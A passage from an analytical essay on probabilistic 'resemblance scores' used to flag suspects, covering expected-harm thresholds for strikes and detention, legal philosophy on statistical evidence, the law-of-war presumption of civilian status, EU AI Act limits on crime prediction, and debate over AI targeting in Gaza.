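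Israeli officers described limits on bystander deaths for strikes on junior targets, the lower of which was 15. If a strike is expected to kill 15 bystanders and its target has a 90% chance of being a member, the expected number of innocent deaths is 15.1. The strike then does less harm than not striking only if leaving a real member alone would be as bad as about 17 civilian deaths. If one member in a hundred ever takes part in an attack, the average attack would have to kill nearly 1,700 people. An army would also count other benefits, such as weakening the group, but they would have to be very large to make up the difference.

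### Acting on the average or on the lowest value

The service usually has a range of probabilities instead of a single *p*. If it can estimate how likely each value is, it can just put their weighted average into the formula, because expected harm changes in proportion to *p*.

Consider the 9,820 unlisted people in the territory who often change phones. Their chance of membership is 7.3% if the service catches all kinds of member equally often, and 0.2% if it mostly catches phone-changers. If both are equally likely, the average is 3.8%, which is above the 1% threshold for a phone call. The lowest value is below it. Using the harms in the table, calling everyone has these results:

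| | Members called | Innocent people called | Harm prevented | Harm done | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even detection | 720 | 9,100 | 71,280 | 9,100 | 62,180 |
| Uneven detection | 20 | 9,800 | 1,980 | 9,800 | −7,820 |

Calling is a reasonable bet, since the possible gain is about eight times the possible loss and an unnecessary phone call is soon over.

Detention is different. For the 400 civil-defence workers, the data fit both a 0% and a 100% chance of membership. Suppose the service is 95% sure that civil defence is a wing of the armed group. Each worker's average probability is then 95%, which is above the threshold for detention, so the service would detain all 400. The formula treats this the same as detaining 400 unrelated people of whom 20 are innocent. The expected number of innocent detainees is 20 in both cases, but with the workers there is a one-in-twenty chance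 that all 400 are innocent and the service has wrongly detained the territory's fire brigade. Someone who acts on the lowest defensible value, 0%, would detain none of them.

Neither rule is safe to apply mechanically. The average depends on weights the data can't supply, so a service can raise a man's average above the threshold just by being confident. The lowest value depends on which assumptions count as defensible. If the service might have caught members in any pattern, the lowest value for an unlisted phone-changer is zero, and the service could not even call him.

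It seems sensible to use the average for actions the service can undo and the lowest value for actions it can't. When the two rules disagree, getting more information, for instance from a random audit, is often more useful than applying either one.

### Gatecrashers and buses

So far, only the size of the probability has mattered. Many lawyers and philosophers think that where it came from matters too, and that some probabilities are the wrong kind of evidence however high they are.

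L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organizers sue one of the spectators, knowing nothing else about him. There is a 50.1% chance that he did not pay, and a civil court only needs to find a claim more likely true than not. But if the organizers win against him, by the same reasoning they should win against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid. Even if only ten people had paid, making the chance 99%, it would still seem wrong to hold a man liable merely for having been there.

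The blue-bus case is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a Massachusetts lawsuit of 1945. In the philosophers' version, a bus forces a driver off the road at night, and she can't tell whose it was. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the town's buses. Most people think that isn't enough to make the company pay. In a variant, two companies run equal numbers of buses, and a witness who identifies buses correctly 80% of the time says that this one was blue. The probability is again 80%, but most people would accept the witness's evidence.

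Judith Jarvis Thomson argues in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that evidence against someone must have the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. If the bus was blue, its color caused the witness to say so. The company's market share has no such connection to this accident.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). A belief is *sensitive* if the person probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said "red", but the Blue Bus Company would still have run 80% of the buses. Enoch and colleagues think courts should care about incentives rather than sensitivity for its own sake. If a court fines people because most of the crowd sneaked in, buying a ticket doesn't protect anyone from the fine.

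Resemblance scores fall on both sides of these lines, depending on which features produced the score:

| Why a man's score is high | Is it causally connected to his being a member? | Would it be different if he had never joined? |
|---|---|---|
| The group makes him change phones every month | Yes | Yes |
| His brother is on the known list | Perhaps, if his brother recruited him | No |
| He bought a phone that a member once used | No | No |
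| He lives in a district with many known cases | Probably not | No |

So Thomson's requirement would not exclude such scores altogether. But a classifier learns only that phone changes and membership go together. It does not learn whether this man changes phones because he belongs to a group or because he drives a taxi and wears them out.

The sensitivity test is easy to misapply by using the rate at which a classifier flags innocent people in general. Even if that rate is only 1%, an innocent man with the flagged man's job, brother and secondhand phone might have a 60% chance of being flagged. To judge whether the man would have been flagged had he been innocent, the service would have to know how often the program flags innocent people like him, and it has no confirmed examples of them.

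Flagging people because of their relatives weakens the incentive to stay out of a group. Suppose a service detains everyone it flags. If the score depends on conduct, joining the group might raise a young man's risk of detention from 1% to 90%. If the score depends only on who his brother is, the risk is the same whether he joins or not, so the threat gives him no reason to stay out. This argument from incentives is weaker in war, at least as a matter of law, because an attack on a fighter is not a punishment, but civilians still have good reason to want their safety to depend on what they do.

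Frederick Schauer rejects the distinction that both accounts try to explain. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argues that all evidence is ultimately statistical. We believe a witness because people with similar eyesight, in similar light, are usually right. He concludes that if 80% is enough from a witness, it should be enough from a count of buses, and he attributes the reluctance to accept the count to a prejudice in favor of stories.

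Schauer is right that nobody has found a clean line between statistical and individualized evidence. His argument means we can't reject a resemblance score just because it is statistical, but it also means we can't excuse a bad one. A court can question a witness about the light and test her eyesight, but a service with only a known list and an unlabeled pool can't establish whether a firefighter's 62.5% should be zero.

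The dispute also matters less in practice than it seems to when the search is for a rare group. Raising a flagged person's probability from 8% to the 99% in the table takes further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,100. Another feature shared with known cases will almost never be that strong. Seeing the man fire a rocket might be, and Thomson, Enoch and Schauer would all be satisfied by that evidence.

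### Doubt in the law of war

The main treaty rule on doubtful targets is article 50(1) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian." The Protocol binds 174 states. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but international courts have treated the rule as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

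The article doesn't specify how much doubt is needed for the rule to apply, and states have read it differently. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Under the declaration, printed in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998), the rule also doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

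In its 2015 law of war manual, the US Defense Department denied that customary law presumed people to be civilians. The department reversed this position in a 2023 revision. Its General Counsel, Caroline Krass, described the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* as a "legal duty" to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Under the revised manual, soldiers may still attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

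Several military lawyers disliked the change, and Arthur van Coller surveys the argument in *2023 DoD Manual Revision – Redefining Doubt* (2023). One critic, Brian Cox, objects that a commander almost always has some doubt about a target, so a presumption is useless to him unless he knows how much certainty overcomes it. Van Coller points out that the Protocol's drafters had replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the rule about people to make it easier for soldiers to understand. He would simply tell soldiers to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian.

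In *2023 DoD Manual Revision – Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023), Michael Schmitt, who supports the revision, argues against looking for one fixed level of certainty. He thinks an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. This is close to the cost threshold. With the harms in the table, killing requires a probability of 99%. If the person is suspected of being a commander fifty times as dangerous as an ordinary member, the requirement falls to 99/(99 + 50), or 66%.

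Under Schmitt's principle, an attacker may accept very little doubt about any junior suspect on a long list, because each is worth little as a target. The officers who described Lavender reported nearly the opposite, saying that junior targets got the most cursory checks.

The International Committee of the Red Cross also rejects a fixed standard. Its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which is influential but not binding, allows more doubt than a criminal court would. It requires the "level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances", taking into account the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm an error would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people.

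The ICRC is much stricter about what the attacker must be certain of. A member of an armed group loses civilian protection only if his continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities. Recruiters, financiers, administrators and people who smuggle or hide weapons generally keep it. Even a civilian who has fought several times regains protection between acts, because his past conduct "does not allow a reliable prediction" of what he will do next. So a program that estimates the chance that a man is on an armed group's payroll, or that he will fight one day, estimates the wrong probability, however well calibrated it is.

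### European rules on predicting crime

European Union law comes closer to naming resemblance scores. Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity." The European Commission's *Recital 42* gives examples of characteristics that are not enough on their own: nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

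The required link to a criminal activity resembles Thomson's causal requirement. A man's debts may predict fraud, but they aren't traces of a fraud he has committed.

The ban is narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't cover a system that also considers other elements, if they are "real, substantial, and meaningful." It also doesn't cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offenses, so a tax authority could still rank firms for audit, as the Greek researchers did. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. A system that the police also use must comply, but the guidelines don't explain where law enforcement ends and national security begins.

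The ban is in force as of December 2026. An amending regulation of July 2026 added two unrelated prohibitions, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Crime-prediction tools that fall outside the ban count as "high-risk", which brings requirements such as human oversight, but the same regulation postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI*.

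The Dutch probation service ran an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found its risk estimates were wrong in a quarter of cases, and the justice ministry told the service to fix the algorithm or stop using it.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), before the Act existed, the EU's Court of Justice considered automated systems that flag people as suspects. The case concerned the 2016 directive under which police screen airline bookings by comparing them with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court took into account that at least five in six of the people identified in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly matched.

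The court upheld the directive anyway but interpreted it strictly. The human review of each match must use objective criteria, and the police may not rely on the automated result alone for a decision that seriously affects someone. This fits the thresholds in the invented table fairly well, where a 17% chance of being right would justify the search but not detention.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention and review. It reasoned that criteria that change by themselves are not pre-determined. It added that if nobody can work out why a program singled out a passenger, that passenger may be unable to challenge the result in court.

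A PU classifier trained once, examined and then frozen might satisfy the wording of that limit, but the concern about opacity would remain. If the classifier is a forest of several hundred decision trees, telling the passenger that he resembles earlier suspects gives him very little to contest.

### What people would permit

The most cautious supporters of scoring would use it only to generate leads, as Taipale and the National Research Council proposed for data mining. The danger is that the same evidence can be counted twice, as when a high score puts a man in a file and another analyst later treats the file as a reason to suspect him.

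Many governments and armies would let a score contribute to a person's decision. This is sound in principle. If a flagged person has an 8% chance of membership, an accusation with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises that chance to 64%, provided the informer knows nothing of the score. But if the informer named him only because officers had already been asking about him, the chance may hardly rise.

A decision-maker must also be able to disregard the score. Emelie Andersin, writing for the Lieber Institute, warns of *anchoring*, in which a commander who first sees a high confidence score lets it influence how they judge everything else. A simple precaution would be for the reviewer to assess the other evidence before seeing the score.

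Some military analysts argue that these systems could save civilian lives. In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (2025), Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute writes that analysts who can process more data could build a more rigorous picture of each target, and that deaths from mistaken identity would fall if the threshold were demanding. The argument is serious because the alternative to a machine is often a tired soldier working from the same poor intelligence. If an army picks 1,000 targets by hand and 80% are correct, a system that is correct 90% of the time would cut the number of people wrongly targeted from 200 to 100.

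That saving disappears if the army uses the system to strike more people. At 2,000 targets, the number wrongly targeted is back to 200, and at 5,000 it is 500. Sylvia concludes from the available evidence that this is roughly what happened in Gaza, where she thinks the Israeli military used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it. So a claim of greater precision doesn't establish that a system protects civilians unless the army also commits to a fixed number of strikes.

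Human Rights Watch opposes the practice more broadly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June 2026, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. This isn't a demand for a permanent ban. The moratorium would last until states had met several conditions:

- The systems use no unreliable data and no data gathered in violation of human rights.
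- People keep meaningful control, at a speed and scale they can mentally cope with.
- Nobody automates life-and-death decisions in practice while keeping a human in the process for show.
- The systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

In its briefing, Human Rights Watch worries mainly that armies will come to treat probabilities as substitutes for legal judgment, and that civilians will be less protected as a result. An army that chooses a method which produces targets faster than anyone can verify them creates its own time pressure. Human Rights Watch argues that the army can't use that pressure to excuse skipping the checks, though the ICRC's mention of urgency might seem to invite that defense.

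The case for a moratorium is strong where an army kills people based on scores that no outsider has tested, but the moratorium's conditions would be harder to apply. An officer who gets a name from a program could say that the program wasn't the "basis" of his decision, whether he spent a week or 20 seconds confirming the name by other means. Explainability is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A simple points system could show that it gave an innocent firefighter a high score because he telephones the same people as the firefighters on the known list.
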